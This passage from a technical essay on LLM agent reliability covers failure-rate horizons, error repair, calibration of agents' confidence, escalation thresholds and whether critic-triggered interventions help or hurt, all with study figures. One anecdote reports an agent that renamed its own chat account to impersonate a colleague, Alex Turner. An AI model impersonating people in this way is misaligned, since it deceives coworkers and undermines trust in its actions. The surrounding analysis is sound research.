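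A constant failure rate implies that the 50% horizon is about three times as long as the 80% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was four times as long, at 59 minutes against 15. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, reports that it was four to six times as long across models, so success fell off faster on short tasks than a constant rate predicts.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the failure rate is constant. A more flexible curve has a shape parameter that is 1 if the rate is constant and lower if it falls during the task. The parameter was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. This looks like evidence that agents recover from errors, or at least that they are fairly unlikely to fail after a good start.

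However, the curve can't establish that. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on half of all tasks and a 30% chance on the other half, and these chances never change. Its average success rate is 60% for one-hour tasks, 45% for two-hour tasks and 38% for three-hour tasks. The apparent failure rate falls from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second and 16% in the third, because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that curves like METR's, however precisely measured, are compatible with a failure rate that rises within every task.

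Repeated runs can show whether the failure rate changes during a task. If every task has a constant failure rate, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task, which is 45% of the time in the example. If the two short runs both succeed more often than the long run, the failure rate rises as a task goes on, and if less often, it falls.

Zhao applied this idea to METR's records and found no clear sign of a falling rate in any model. For nine of the ten strongest models in the newer data, the rate seemed to rise. But when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people, the rate didn't seem to rise for any of the ten. Both results also depend on the assumption that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, which was false in Zhao's own experiments. METR's data therefore don't settle whether errors multiply.

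Human time is also a problematic measure of task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. If the failure rate per minute were constant, the 30-minute tasks should be much harder.

Horizons have become much longer since March 2025, when the best was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If the failure rate is constant, a model with a 27-hour horizon has a 97.5% chance of getting through each hour. Fewer errors or better repair could explain the longer horizons. METR's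 2025 paper gives some support to better repair, since newer models in its sample of transcripts adapted to mistakes more often instead of repeating failed actions.

A firm that needs 99% reliability should be careful with these numbers, because they depend heavily on how the failure rate is assumed to change over time. For a model with a 27-hour horizon, the 99% horizon is 23 minutes if the rate is constant, but about 84 seconds if the shape parameter is 0.6.

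### How often agents repair their mistakes

Records of individual errors provide more direct evidence. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 727 runs in which an agent made at least one error. The agent completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where it repaired every error, 20.6% of those where it repaired none and 18.0% of those where it repaired only some.

The strict product rule is too pessimistic because agents repair some of their errors. Not every step was necessary either, since about a fifth of runs with no repairs succeeded. But repairing only some of the errors was no better than repairing none. This fits the product rule, since one remaining error can be enough to ruin the result. Some of the 40-point gap may come from easy tasks, where errors are simpler to fix and success is more likely anyway.

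Repair rates vary widely. In the same work, which paired earlier errors with later ones, agents repaired the later error in 56.8% of pairs. They did so in 76.0% of pairs when both errors were of the same type and 47.5% when they weren't. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of runs on one set of tool-use tasks and 96% on another. It later repaired only 18.7% of its wrong steps, and fixed all of them in 14.2% of the runs with errors. A language model judged which steps were wrong, so these rates are approximate.

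These figures count repairs made at any later point, so they are less encouraging than the 30% per step in the model above. If the agent had ten more steps in which to fix each error, 56.8% would correspond to a repair chance of about 8% per step, and 18.7% to about 2%. With a 5% error rate per step, a 20-step run would end up right 64% or 46% of the time, respectively. Both are better than the 36% from the product rule, but well below the 86% from the model with 30% repair.

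Agents often miss earlier errors that they have the evidence to notice. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents succeed in repairing errors.

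Their introduction describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. This run was lost after a few bad decisions, so treating each turn as an independent chance to fail would describe it poorly.

A check when one agent passes work to another can catch some errors before they spread. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) classified the errors at these handovers in 824 logs from multi-agent systems. Wrong intermediate results made up 36.8%, missing information 29.1% and confusion about what a name or value referred to 27.3%. The rest came from giving work to an agent that lacked the skill for it. Their system, AgentAsk, asks a short question when a message looks incomplete or doubtful. It improved accuracy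 by up to 4.69%, with less than 10% extra cost and delay. This improvement is useful, but too small to suggest that handover errors explain most failures.

### Measuring repair in a pipeline

A developer can first compare a pipeline's success rate with the product of its steps' success rates. If the five-step pipeline above succeeds 88% of the time instead of the predicted 80%, later steps may be repairing errors, or the errors may be concentrated in a few difficult cases. The developer can't tell which from this comparison alone.

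Checkpoints can show whether errors multiply. For a sample of runs, a reviewer records after each step whether the work so far is right. These records give the two rates in the repair model, which are how often right work goes wrong and how often wrong work becomes right again. If the second rate is close to zero, errors multiply. Running the same cases several times also shows whether the same ones keep failing.

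Errors at a reliable step are rare, so it may be quicker to plant some. The developer could take 100 test claims that the pipeline normally gets right and, after the first step, replace the date of the power cut with a wrong one that would change the payout. If the pipeline still produces 80 correct payouts, the later steps catch about 80% of such errors, give or take eight points, and this figure can be used directly in L. Planted errors may be easier to detect than the model's own, which tend to look plausible to the same model, so the catch rate for real errors is probably lower.

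Finally, the developer can run a step on its own and then inside the full pipeline, with correct inputs both times. If the step is less accurate inside the pipeline, the extra material in its context is probably the cause, and removing what the step doesn't need is a simpler fix to try before escalating.

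## What miscalibrated confidence does to later decisions

An agent has only estimates of its own success rates, and small errors in them can build up over a run. If a model rates each of 20 steps 98% likely to be right, the product rule gives the run a 67% chance of success. If the model is right on only 95% of steps, the true chance is 36%, so an error of three percentage points per step leads to an error of 31 points for the run.

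The product of the step confidences can also be wrong when each one is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues give an example in which one coin toss decides both steps of a run. Each step is right half the time, so 50% confidence is calibrated for both, and the product is 25%. But the run succeeds half the time if heads makes both steps right, and never succeeds if heads makes the first step right and tails the second.

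In practice, as with the easy and hard claims earlier, the product is usually too low. Lin and colleagues tested two models on ALFWorld household tasks and found that, after the first few steps, the product of the steps' true success rates understated the chance that every step so far was right. So when an agent's multiplied confidence is far too high, the likely cause is overconfidence at the individual steps. That overconfidence can be much larger than three points. Kaddour and colleagues report that some coding agents predicted success on 77% of tasks and succeeded on 22%.

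### What a bias costs

In the claims example, the agent should ask the reviewer whenever its chance of being right about coverage is below 0.91. Suppose its true chance on one claim is 0.87, but the model is overconfident by five points and reports 0.92. The agent then carries on without asking, at an expected loss of 0.13 × $200 = $26, when the reviewer would have cost $18.

The same bias changes the decision only when the true chance is between 0.86 and 0.91. It does no harm at 0.70, where the agent still asks, or at 0.95, where it should carry on anyway. The avoidable loss is $10 at 0.86, the maximum under Shaikh's bound for a gap of 0.05, and falls to zero at 0.91. If 10% of all checks are spread evenly over this range, the bias costs an average of $0.50 per check. A ten-point bias would cost about $2 per check, because the range would be twice as wide and the average loss within it twice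 as large.

Underconfidence costs money too, since the agent pays for reviews it doesn't need. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in either direction. In the earlier example with four groups of checks, the best threshold cost $8.60 per check. A model overconfident by nine points would keep the group with 83% accuracy, raising the cost to $11.80. A model underconfident by six points would send the group with 96% accuracy to the reviewer, raising the cost to $11.60.

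A developer can easily correct a constant bias in a model's confidence after measuring it. If the confidence is always five percentage points too high, the developer can raise the cut-off from 0.91 to 0.96. Errors that vary from case to case are harder to correct.

### Confident mistakes get through

A confidence threshold tends to select the steps where the model's confidence is too high. Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.88 on each of 1,000 checks, so all of them should go to the reviewer. The model's estimates are noisy, at 0.96 for half of the checks and 0.80 for the other half. The average estimate is correct, but the agent handles the 500 checks rated 0.96 itself, and those estimates are eight percentage points too high. Each of these checks has an expected cost of $24, instead of the $18 it would cost to send it to the reviewer.

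The only mistakes that then reach later steps are in decisions the model rated 0.91 or higher. If the payout step re-examines only coverage decisions rated below 0.91, it will miss all these mistakes, because the agent has already sent every decision below 0.91 to the reviewer.

An agent's own history can make this worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) point out that once an agent has acted on a mistaken belief, the mistake becomes part of the context it relies on in later steps. Their remedy is to keep each step's stated confidence in the agent's memory, with a short explanation of any doubts. On ALFWorld, this reduced the calibration error of the confidence stated at the last step from 0.306 to 0.109. The Brier score improved less, from 0.258 to 0.220. The method can pass on only the doubts that the model expresses, so a mistake made with full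 confidence still appears in the context as fact.

### Escalating changes the later scores

Developers often choose a threshold from runs in which the small model acted alone. In deployment, the fallback model takes some of the steps, so the small model may have to continue from situations it might never have reached on its own. Its confidence scores in those situations can follow a different pattern.

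Piatrashyn and colleagues acknowledge this problem in ReDAct, which made fewer large-model calls than they had planned. They suggest adjusting the threshold during a warm-up period, with escalation switched on, until the average number of calls matches the budget. This works because calls are easy to count. A threshold meant to limit errors needs labelled steps from the combined system, and the developer must collect new ones whenever the fallback changes.

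Stopping runs leaves gaps in the records, just as escalating only some cases does. If a monitor stops 200 of 1,000 runs, nobody learns how many of the 200 would have succeeded, so it is worth letting a small random share of them continue where that is safe.

Even a fixed limit on steps can distort measurements of calibration. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) examined 308 runs of a shopping task, after excluding runs that ended because of badly formatted output. The agent finished 163 of them and reached the step limit in the other 145. The unfinished runs were three times as long, which suggests harder tasks, but the agent's average stated confidence was almost the same in both groups. A developer who checked calibration only on the finished runs would omit nearly half the data, and overconfidence is probably worst in the omitted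 runs.

### One threshold for several models

A pipeline may use different models for different steps, and their confidence scores are not on the same scale. Suppose a score of 0.91 means 97% accuracy for the model that extracts the facts but 85% for the model that checks coverage. If the agent uses a cut-off of 0.91 for both, it sends sound extractions for review and accepts doubtful coverage decisions.

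*Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration* (2026) corrects each model's confidence separately with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. The constant is fitted on labelled cases. For a choice between two answers, dividing the log-odds by 1.32 lowers a confidence of 0.98 to 0.95. The model's preferred answer stays the same. A developer who replaces one model needs to refit only that model's constant and the related calibration statistics.

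When a single model chooses between two possible answers, temperature scaling doesn't change how the cases rank by confidence, so it makes no difference to a cut-off that the developer has tuned on real outcomes. It matters when a router compares scores from different models or uses a score as a probability in the cost rule. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) tested a router that sends each question to a small or a large model depending on the difference between their confidence scores. Temperature scaling improved accuracy on all five language datasets, which covered coding, mathematics and exam questions, whatever share of the questions the small model handled.

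Some systems standardise models' scores without using labelled data. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (2025) reports that picking the answer with the highest raw token probability systematically favours models whose probabilities are generally higher. It therefore subtracts each model's average score and divides by the standard deviation. This removes the unfair advantage, but it also removes any score difference that reflects a real difference in average accuracy, so an answer scoring slightly above a weak model's average can be chosen over one scoring at a strong model's average.

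Other signals that a router uses can change scale. In the system described in *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026), gates take as input a numerical encoding of each model's messages. Replacing a model invalidates the gates' thresholds. Without a correction, accuracy dropped by 18 points and took more than 20 queries to recover. The correction requires 64 sample queries to the new model.

Rescaling confidence scores can't help when a model gives nearly every case the same score. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested pairs of small and large models on marking 2,100 items of educational work, using every confidence threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. One of the three small models, Gemini Lite, had such a narrow range of stated confidence that no threshold brought the pair close to the large model's accuracy.

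### How eight models decide when to ask

An agent that decides for itself when to escalate can also err in estimating its own accuracy and in choosing whether to act on that estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to measure the two separately.

The tests used records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate more highly. A fifth set, about moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, was a secondary check. Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case, explained its reasoning in one sentence and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or pass the decision to a person.

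In the main condition, the case came with a note from a simple decision tree, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Different notes stated different accuracies, so the researchers could fit a straight line to each model's escalation rates. The line crosses 50% at the model's implicit threshold, the default described earlier for a few of the models. The full set is:

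| Family | Smaller model | Threshold | Larger model | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 9B | 56% | 397B | 81% |
| GPT-5 | nano | 91% | mini | 53% |
| Llama | 3.3 70B | above 100% | 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Mistral | Small 24B | 85% | Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy. The larger model is more cautious in two families and less cautious in the other two, so a firm can't predict whether an upgrade will send its staff more cases or fewer.

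To estimate what a model believed about its own accuracy, the researchers measured how often it escalated without a note stating its accuracy. They then found the stated accuracy at which it had escalated equally often. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. Average estimates ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while the models' actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

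GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but the averages again hid large errors. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan cases and overestimated it by up to 27 points on some comments. A threshold on these estimates would send many good loan decisions to a person and keep many bad decisions about comments.

This measure of belief is indirect. It assumes that a model applies the same threshold with and without the note. A straight line also fits some models poorly because their escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose. Mixtral 8x7B appears to be both the most overconfident model and one of the most reluctant to act. That could be true, or the note could have changed how it approached the decision.

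#### Prompts and fine-tuning

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong decision costs four times as much as asking, which puts the best threshold at 75%. They counted how often each model made the choice that this threshold implies:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy note only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
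| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both reasoning and cost information. With reasoning alone, its predictions became more accurate, but it escalated less often and handled too many cases itself. GPT-5-mini improved with cost information alone, possibly because it always does a little reasoning.

Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the note, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases, including on the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

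This is less of a solution than it seems, because the note supplied the model's accuracy, which is the hard part to estimate. Without the note, the model invented an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. Even that score overstates the model's ability, because a guess of 80% leads to the same choice as the true accuracy at most of the cost ratios tested (2, 4, 8, 10, 20 and 50, with best thresholds from 50% to 98%). At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the estimate matters, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

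So the training taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to estimate its own accuracy. A line of code can apply the rule just as well. The agent still needs a good estimate of p, which could come from a probe or the firm's record of similar cases.

### Calibrating a whole run

Estimating the chance of success directly from the whole run avoids multiplying doubtful step scores. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) does this with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which computes 48 numbers from the token probabilities in a finished run. These numbers measure how confidence changes between steps, how much it varies within a step, how high it was in the first and last steps, and how long the run was. A logistic model, fitted to a few hundred labelled runs, combines them into one probability of success.

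The smaller version of the method, which discards features that don't help, gave these results on short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate science questions (GPQA) and very hard expert questions (HLE):

| Test | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, new method | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
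| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The method's most impressive calibration result is on HLE, but most of that gain came from putting the estimates on the right scale. The estimates were hardly better at separating good runs from bad ones.

Zhang and colleagues also propose the method as a reliability layer that can work across tasks without retraining, but the evidence is mixed. A calibrator trained on SimpleQA worked well on another set of factual questions, with an error of 0.070, but its error on GPQA was 0.304. A calibrator trained on multiple-choice exams had an error of about 0.50 on HLE.

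A general calibrator trained on seven datasets was tested on GAIA, a set of multi-step assistant tasks. It had the lowest calibration error, 0.118, compared with 0.142 for the best calibrator trained on GAIA. But the calibrator trained on GAIA had the better AUROC (0.686 against 0.647) and the better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245, where lower is better). Always predicting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so the general calibrator scored only slightly better than a constant guess. A firm will probably need to label runs of its own tasks to train a more informative calibrator.

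Mammen and colleagues tested the method separately, with three small models on three kinds of coding task. Its AUROC ranged from 0.575 to 0.800 and was higher than that of a calibrated average of token probabilities in all nine combinations, so the pattern of confidence over a run contains extra information. In every combination, at least one of their two methods based on the model's internal activations did better on both AUROC and Brier score.

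All these results are for completed runs. The method can help an agent decide whether to accept a result or have someone review it, but the estimate comes too late to stop an early mistake from affecting later steps.

### Inherited uncertainty

Another approach estimates how much of the doubt about a step comes from earlier steps. Suppose the date of a power cut on a scanned form could be read as 1 July or 7 July, and the policy began on 3 July. Once the model that checks coverage has a date, it gives its answer a high confidence score, even though the answer depends entirely on an uncertain reading two steps earlier.

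Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a decision into two parts:

total uncertainty = uncertainty that remains when the earlier decisions are fixed + uncertainty inherited from the earlier decisions.

The inherited part is the mutual information between this decision and the earlier ones, or how much knowing the earlier decisions reduces uncertainty about this one. In the example, all the uncertainty about coverage is inherited.

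UProp estimates the inherited uncertainty by sampling ten complete runs, because calculating it exactly would mean exploring every path the agent could have taken. At each step of a run, it draws ten possible decisions, follows one and measures how much the other nine differ from it. The more they differ, the more uncertainty the next step inherits.

On tasks in a Linux operating system, UProp's average AUROC across five models was 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best method that averages separate step scores. On questions that require several searches, it was 0.628, compared with 0.593. Removing the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps lowered UProp's AUROC on the Linux tasks by four to seven points for every model. Earlier uncertainty is therefore informative, although simple averaging captures most of that information.

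With its default settings, UProp would need about 500 model calls instead of five for a claim with five steps. The agent also can't make ten trial runs if its actions have real effects. UProp measures how much two decisions differ by comparing their text, so "1 July" and "7 July" look almost identical, while two commands that do the same thing may look quite different.

UProp measures variation, not error. If the form says 1 July and the model reads it as 7 July every time, both parts of the uncertainty are zero. Duan and colleagues tested whether the score ranks good runs above bad ones, but not whether it is calibrated, so a developer would still have to convert it into a probability before using it in the cost rule.

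### Scoring every step against the outcome

Raghu and colleagues argue that the usual measures can miss these faults or even encourage them. Besides the limits of AUROC and calibration error already described, they object that scoring a run only by its last, average or lowest confidence, as Zhang, Choubey and colleagues do, can reward dishonest estimates.

Applying a Brier score to the average of an agent's confidence estimates can reward overconfidence at later steps. For example, an agent might start with a 50% chance of success, and after the second step the evidence puts the chance at either 80% or 20%. In the good case, honest estimates of 0.5 and 0.8 average 0.65. If the agent reports 1.0 at the second step instead, the average is 0.75, which is closer to the true 80% and so gets a better expected score. In the bad case, reporting 0 instead of 0.2 moves the average from 0.35 to 0.25,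 which is closer to the true 20%.

Raghu and colleagues instead score every estimate separately against the final outcome:

score for the run = sum over steps of (weight of the step × score of that step's estimate).

The score for each estimate must be strictly proper, meaning that reporting the true probability gives a better average score than any other report. One such score is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. If a run fails, an estimated 0.95 chance of success scores −3.0, while an estimate of 0.60 scores −0.9. Skewing one step's estimate to offset another's cannot improve the run's score, so honest estimates at every step are best.

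One test of this used 201 customer-service tasks and the model Gemma 4 31B, which nearly always stated a confidence of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. A standard correction fitted to past outcomes changed the AUROC by only 0.01 but raised the average log score by 5.67. Part of that increase comes from the choice of scoring rule, since a stated 1.00 on a failed run would score minus infinity without a cap. It is more informative to compare the scores with that of a constant forecast equal to the average success rate. The raw confidence scored far worse than the constant, and the corrected confidence scored only 0.008 better. The correction made the confidence values safe to use in a cost calculation, but they still gave almost no information about individual runs.

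Checking calibration separately at different points in a run also helps. Lin and colleagues found that pooling all the points hid overconfidence that appeared only late. In their tests on runs of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

#### Training the estimates

A proper score can also serve as a training reward. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to state its confidence at every step, with a reward of

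1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the whole run succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance is 36% and the model reports 67%, as in the 20-step example, its average reward is 0.096 lower than if it had reported 36%.

In live training on ALFWorld, this reduced calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the version of the reward. A control rewarded only for writing its confidence in the right format gained 0.02, which could be chance.

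The improvement came mainly from recognising tasks that the agent would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task was still hard, though Hathidara found some early signal in a text-based game. Like most early monitors, the trained confidence is therefore more useful for deciding when to switch models than when to retry. In a separate experiment on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and output length had a higher AUROC than the trained confidence on two of the three tasks.

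Before training in that experiment, the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. Training raised those probabilities considerably overall, and on two of the three tasks they tended to be higher in failed runs than in successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.40 and 0.43. A developer who trains a model to state its confidence should therefore recheck any threshold that relies on token probabilities.

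## Does stepping in rescue a failing run?

A warning of failure is useful only if acting on it improves the result. An intervention can recover a run, making it succeed when it would have failed, or disrupt it, making it fail when it would have succeeded. If disruptions outnumber recoveries, the monitor that triggers the interventions lowers the agent's success rate, however well its scores rank runs by risk of failure.

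### An accurate critic that made agents worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters as a monitor, which they call a critic. The training data were 7,636 steps from agents' runs, each labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks outside its training data.

The system stepped in when the critic's predicted chance of failure was above 60%. One version undid the agent's last action and let it try again. The other let the action stand and added a warning that it might lead to failure. The system could step in up to three times in a run of up to 15 actions. Each version was tested with and without a correction for the critic's overconfidence, making four variants.

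They tested three agents on 100 HotPotQA questions, which require facts from several articles, 30 GAIA assistant tasks and 202 ALFWorld household tasks:

| Tasks | Agent | Success without the critic | Best variant | Worst variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
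| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Even with the best variant, MiniMax lost about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld, where Qwen almost always failed without help. That gain may be due to chance, because its p-value was 0.014 and the usual correction for testing four variants requires one below 0.0125.

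All the disruptions came from interventions in the first two steps, in runs where the agent alone would have answered correctly almost at once. In one example, the agent had to name the star of *Roseanne* who appears in *Scream 2*. It had the right answer immediately, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search, which triggered further interventions until the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of HotPotQA runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

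A more detailed warning, written by the agent's own model, raised Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached without a critic. The same kind of warning lowered MiniMax's rate from 36.7% to 24.7%.

The critic was less accurate in use than its AUROC suggests. In one set of HotPotQA runs, the system intervened at least three times in 78 of 100 runs, although Qwen alone solved 58 of the questions. So it must have interrupted at least 36 potentially successful runs at least three times each. A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem. The best one tried gave 54% success.

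Intervening at random, at the same rate as the critic, gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from the intervention itself, not poor timing. But a critic that can detect hard questions but not bad steps would produce the same result, and they don't report a within-task AUROC that could rule this out.

#### Perfect prediction

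Their stronger evidence is an estimate of what a perfect critic could achieve by undoing actions only in runs that would otherwise fail. They compare this with making two complete runs and always choosing the better one:

| Agent on HotPotQA | Gain from perfectly timed interventions | Gain from choosing the better of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 points | 11.0 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 points | 6.7 points |
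| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 points | 11.0 points |

For Qwen, undoing actions recovered 18% of the failures, while a fresh attempt recovered 26%. However, a fresh attempt requires a full extra run and a perfect judge. On 19 tasks where one run succeeded and the other failed, choosing by the critic's scores picked the successful run only nine times.

### When recoveries outweigh disruptions

Let f be the share of runs that fail without the intervention. Of those failing runs, the intervention recovers a share r, and it disrupts a share d of the successful ones. The success rate then changes by

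f × r − (1 − f) × d,

which is positive when

f > d/(r + d).

In a pilot with Qwen on ALFWorld, stepping in rescued about 12% of failing runs (r) and broke about 56% of runs that would have succeeded (d). At those rates, stepping in helps only if the agent fails more than 0.56/0.68, or 82%, of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, so the formula gives a gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 points. If the agent failed only 36% of the time, the same rates would lower its success rate by about 32 points.

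r and d vary with the kind of task, so a developer can't use values measured on one kind for another. At Qwen's 43% failure rate on HotPotQA, the ALFWorld values predict a loss of 27 points, but Qwen lost between two and seven. One likely reason is that an agent's rare successes on very hard tasks are often lucky, so a second attempt would fail on many of them anyway, which makes d look high.

This condition is the cost rule with a free fallback. Without the intervention, the chance of success is p = 1 − f. With it, the chance is q = f × r + (1 − f)(1 − d), so q − p is exactly the change above. Adding the price of intervening gives

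f > (d + c/L)/(r + d).

If c/L is 0.05, the threshold in the pilot rises from 82% to 90%, and stepping in no longer pays.

The critic's accuracy affects both the recovery rate and the disruption rate, d, though Vasudev and colleagues call it a secondary factor. An intervention can recover a failing run only if the critic flags it, and can disrupt a successful run only if the critic flags it by mistake. With no false alarms, d is zero and no disruptions offset the recoveries.

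### Restarts and handovers

The same calculation works for the stronger interventions described earlier. Wang and colleagues restarted coding runs with the same model, and Lei and Huang handed household tasks to a stronger one. Their counts give these rates:

| Intervention | Failure rate without it (f) | Recovered (r) | Disrupted (d) | Helps if f is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo an action (ALFWorld pilot) | 89% | 12% | 56% | 82% |
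| Cold restart | 33% | 14% | 7% | 32% |
| Restart with the old edits | 33% | 20% | 2% | 10% |
| Handover to a stronger model | 82% | 50% | 4% | 8% |

The cold restart had almost no net effect because the failure rate was barely above the threshold. Keeping the edits lowered the threshold mainly by saving runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake.

The losses on HotPotQA and GAIA are therefore a poor guide to what a handover would do. A stronger model can solve many tasks that the first one can't, which raises r, and can finish most tasks that the first one would have solved, which keeps d low. But the 4% is uncertain because it comes from only 48 tasks, and nobody has shown that d stays this low when the first model is already good.

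Advice during a run seems to carry the same risk in coding as in answering questions. Wang and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 comment on a coding agent's work as it went. The comments raised the share of bugs fixed from 48.2% to 52.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, but lowered it from 66.6% to 63.4% for the stronger Qwen3.6-27B.

### What a pilot of 50 tasks can show

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention before deploying it. The developer estimates f, r and d from these runs, and switches the intervention on only if f is safely above the threshold.

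The published figures for the ALFWorld pilot are consistent with 50 tasks run three times each. Without the critic, 16 runs succeeded and 134 failed. With it, 16 of the failures became successes and nine of the successes became failures. The estimate of d comes from only 16 runs, and its 95% interval is roughly 33% to 77%. The interval for r is about 7% to 19%. Combining the ends of these intervals puts the threshold between 64% and 91%, a range that includes the observed failure rate of 89%.

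A simpler check is to compare the 16 recoveries with the nine disruptions. If the intervention made no difference on average, a gap at least this large would appear about 23% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because three runs of one task are not independent. On all 202 tasks, undoing actions added one to two points, compared with 4.7 in the pilot.

A pilot is much better at detecting serious harm. A loss of 26 percentage points, like MiniMax's, would mean about 13 fewer successes in 50 tasks, which a developer would be very unlikely to miss.

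Running the tasks twice without the intervention would also help show how much results vary on their own. In the set of 100 HotPotQA runs, undoing actions disrupted 11 successes and recovered seven failures. But the paper's figures for repeated runs suggest that about five to 11 results would have changed in each direction even without a critic, so much of the apparent disruption and recovery may be ordinary variation.

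### When the stronger model fails too

For a handover, r depends on how well the fallback does on tasks the first model fails. Lei and Huang ran a cheap model and a stronger one, each from the start, on 1,000 training tasks. The stronger model solved 63% of all the tasks and 89% of those the cheap model solved, but only 56% of those the cheap model failed.

The difference can be larger between models of similar strength. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), four models each completed 43 of 61 tasks. The published overlap rates imply that a typical pair shared 12 of their 18 failures, so each model completed only six of the 18 tasks that the other failed. On those tasks q is therefore 33%, compared with 70% overall.

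Some tasks are too hard for every model. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests long coding projects, Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest model and solved 22 of 69 tasks at least once in four attempts. The other 47 included 38 that no model solved, so even a router that always picked the right substitute could have rescued only nine.

No router or cascade can be right on a question that all its models get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses this limit to calculate the most that routing could gain. On a mix of general benchmarks, the best of 15 models scored 92.3% and a perfect router would have scored 96.7%, a gain of 4.4 points. Chen tried four routers that read only the question, and the best achieved 9% of that gain.

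#### From correlation to q

A developer can work out q on the failures from the two error rates and the correlation between the models' errors. If the first model is wrong with probability a, the fallback is wrong with probability b, and the correlation is ρ, then when the first model is wrong, the fallback is also wrong with probability

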